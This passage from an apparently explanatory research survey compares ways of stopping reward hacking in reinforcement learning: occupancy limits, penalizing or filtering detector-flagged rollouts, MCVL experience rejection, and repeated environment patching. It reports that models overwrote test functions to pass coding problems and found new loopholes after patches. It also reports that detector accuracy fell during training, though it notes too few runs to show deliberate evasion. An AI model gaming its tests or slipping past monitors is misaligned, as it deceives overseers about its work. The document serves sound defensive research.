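|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting occupancy beat the base policy in all four environments, while limiting action probabilities failed to do so in two. The insulin reward is the closest to a per-action penalty because it penalizes insulin use. By giving slightly less insulin each time, a policy can stay close to the base policy's action probabilities and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. However, this policy does too little of the penalized action rather than finding a substitute for it.

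The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because that response is its only action. They can differ when a model holds longer conversations or uses tools, but none of the five environments tested this.

The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way, and a wrong choice can lose most of the benefit. In the traffic environment, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as having no limit.

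*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes the same objection. It also reports that the original method still let agents visit situations the base policy never reached, because the network comparing the two policies had not trained long enough. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits. The paper's own method trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a chosen r. This improved worst-case results and stayed competitive on the actual true reward, but the designer still has to choose r.

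### Penalizing or filtering what a detector flags

When a detector flags a suspicious rollout, the designer can penalize it or leave it out of training. One benchmark compared these options using Qwen3-4B, a small language model that learned to pass LeetCode programming problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, 79% of its responses hacked the reward.

With a perfect detector, hacking fell to about 0% when flagged rollouts received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, and to 0.9% when they were filtered out. A detector based on the model's activations was right about 80% of the time. With this detector, the same penalty kept hacking at 0%, but one of the three runs that used filtering learned to hack. A language-model judge caught 85 to 95% of hacks but was right only about half the time overall. The penalty still offered protection with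 this judge, but two of the three runs that used filtering learned to hack.

Filtering did less damage than a penalty when the detector raised a false alarm. At the same detector accuracy, filtered models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized models. A false alarm under filtering only discards a good program, but under a penalty it teaches the model to avoid whatever the program contained.

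The rewards help explain why penalties were better at preventing hacking. If the detector catches a share d of hacks, a hack earns on average

reward for passing − d × penalty

more than an honest failure. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the reward divided by d. In the benchmark, passing earned 3 points and the penalty was also 3. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, a hack still earned 0.3 points more than an honest failure, and one of the three penalized runs learned to hack. A penalty of 4 would have made hacking 0.6 points worse than failing honestly, but it would also have made false alarms more damaging.

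Filtering removes the hacks that the detector catches but doesn't penalize them, and the hacks it misses keep their full reward. As with the algorithms that ignore a supervisor's overrides, the model doesn't learn to avoid the blocked behavior. Heavy filtering can also leave so few rollouts that a small number of missed hacks dominate the update.

A detector is also a counting rule, so training can favor hacks that it misses. In the runs where the model learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one of these runs, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the detectors.

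*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also tests a penalty that rises in proportion to the detector's score. Under a fixed threshold, a response that scores just below the threshold receives no penalty. A proportional penalty removes that advantage, although the model can still benefit from lowering its score.

*Countdown-Code* supports the use of penalties with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four interventions held hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task: penalizing detected hacks, and removing hacks from the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning. The second kept hacking near zero throughout. Both require a reliable way to recognize hacks, but cleaning the examples requires it only once, for a fixed set of data.

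### Rejecting an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop a bad habit before it forms. Their method, MCVL, works with agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL handles a new one as follows:

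1. The agent compares the reward with the one it expected. If they are close, it stores the experience.
2. If they differ, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores both copies using its current estimates, by adding the rewards it predicts over a fixed number of steps to the estimated value of the state they lead to.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

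In Absent Supervisor, for example, the grid world where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, the agents first trained with the supervisor always present, so they expected the penalty. When an agent later took the shortcut unsupervised, it received more reward than it expected. A copy of the agent that learned from this experience took the shortcut more often. By the agent's current estimates, that behavior was still worse, so the agent discarded the experience.

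In four grid worlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If the agent's estimates for both copies are within ε of the truth, the copy that learns from an accepted experience is guaranteed to be at most 2ε worse than the other. But this guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could accumulate.

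MCVL must first train on data in which the hack rarely or never occurs. For the grid worlds, this data came from versions built without the hack. For the robots, random movements were enough because they hardly ever triggered it. In one grid world, 300 steps of this initial training prevented the hack in every run, but without any, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent.

This requirement is a problem when nobody has thought of the substitute, because a designer can't deliberately remove it. If the disk agent's starting data includes overwrites that earned the full reward, its estimates already favor overwriting, and overwriting will pass the check.

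Clean data may also account for much of the success. Opryshko and colleagues tried a simpler agent that stopped updating its reward estimates after the clean training and accepted every experience. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In Absent Supervisor, however, its true performance collapsed, so the check helped in the environment most like a per-action penalty. In the tomato world, MCVL worked only with a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

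Discarding experiences worked better here than penalizing them, the opposite of the result with Qwen3-4B. Penalized experiences stay in the agent's memory and teach the temporary copies to avoid the hack, so the copies no longer show where a new experience would lead.

The MCVL study also tested whether a limit on occupancy could have worked in the four grid worlds, by searching for a penalty strength that would rank the intended policy above both the starting policy and the hacking policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no such strength existed in any of the 10 runs. The intended policy can be as far from the starting policy as the hack is, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevents the improvement. The test compared finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty.

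MCVL would be hard to apply to a language model trained with GRPO, because GRPO has no value estimates for scoring the copies. Training two copies after every surprising reward would also take a lot of compute, since the grid-world experiments used 500 to 7,500 updates for each copy.

### Does repeated patching ever end?

According to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, if a designer discovers a substitute and penalizes or blocks it too, the agent will find another.

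*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) supports this prediction. Over 100 rounds of training and patching in five environments, the number of loopholes kept growing. In environments based on drug patents and credit cards, later exploits followed the wording of the patches but used the same mechanism as before. Many patches had changed the visible reward formula without addressing that mechanism. Most environments reached their highest scores early, though, so finding more loopholes did not generally lead to higher scores.

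Patching can also take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, although some repaired broken tasks rather than exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 47 of the 89 environments in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents. A task often had several different exploits, so the paper recommends searching again after each repair.

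Other results suggest that patching can succeed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, securing the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to look for exploits before training. The agent found many that the developers had not seen, and they kept patching and searching until it could no longer exploit any of the environments. A more capable agent might still find exploits that this one missed.

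Patching is most likely to end when the agent has few possible actions and the designer knows what each one does. If the agent has ten tools that take no inputs, the designer can check every tool. But the agent can still call them in 1,000 different sequences of three, and calls that are harmless alone can be harmful together. If one tool runs any program the agent writes, the designer cannot list everything the agent could do.

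The kind of patch also matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the most effective single measure was protecting the evaluation process, which cut exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access was second, at 36.9%. Each measure can block many exploits at once, including some that nobody has listed.

Total harm shows whether penalizing a substitute has worked. In the opening example, overwrites account for 38 of the 46 files that the agent still destroys per 100 tasks. If penalizing overwrites cuts the total to about 8 and the agent still completes its tasks, it has probably switched to something harmless. If the total stays near 46, the agent has found another harmful substitute.

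Even a successful patch may not erase what the agent has learned, as Beigi and colleagues found when they reintroduced their flawed tests. A designer who finds a substitute late in training may therefore do better to fix the penalty and restart from a version of the agent saved before it discovered the substitute.
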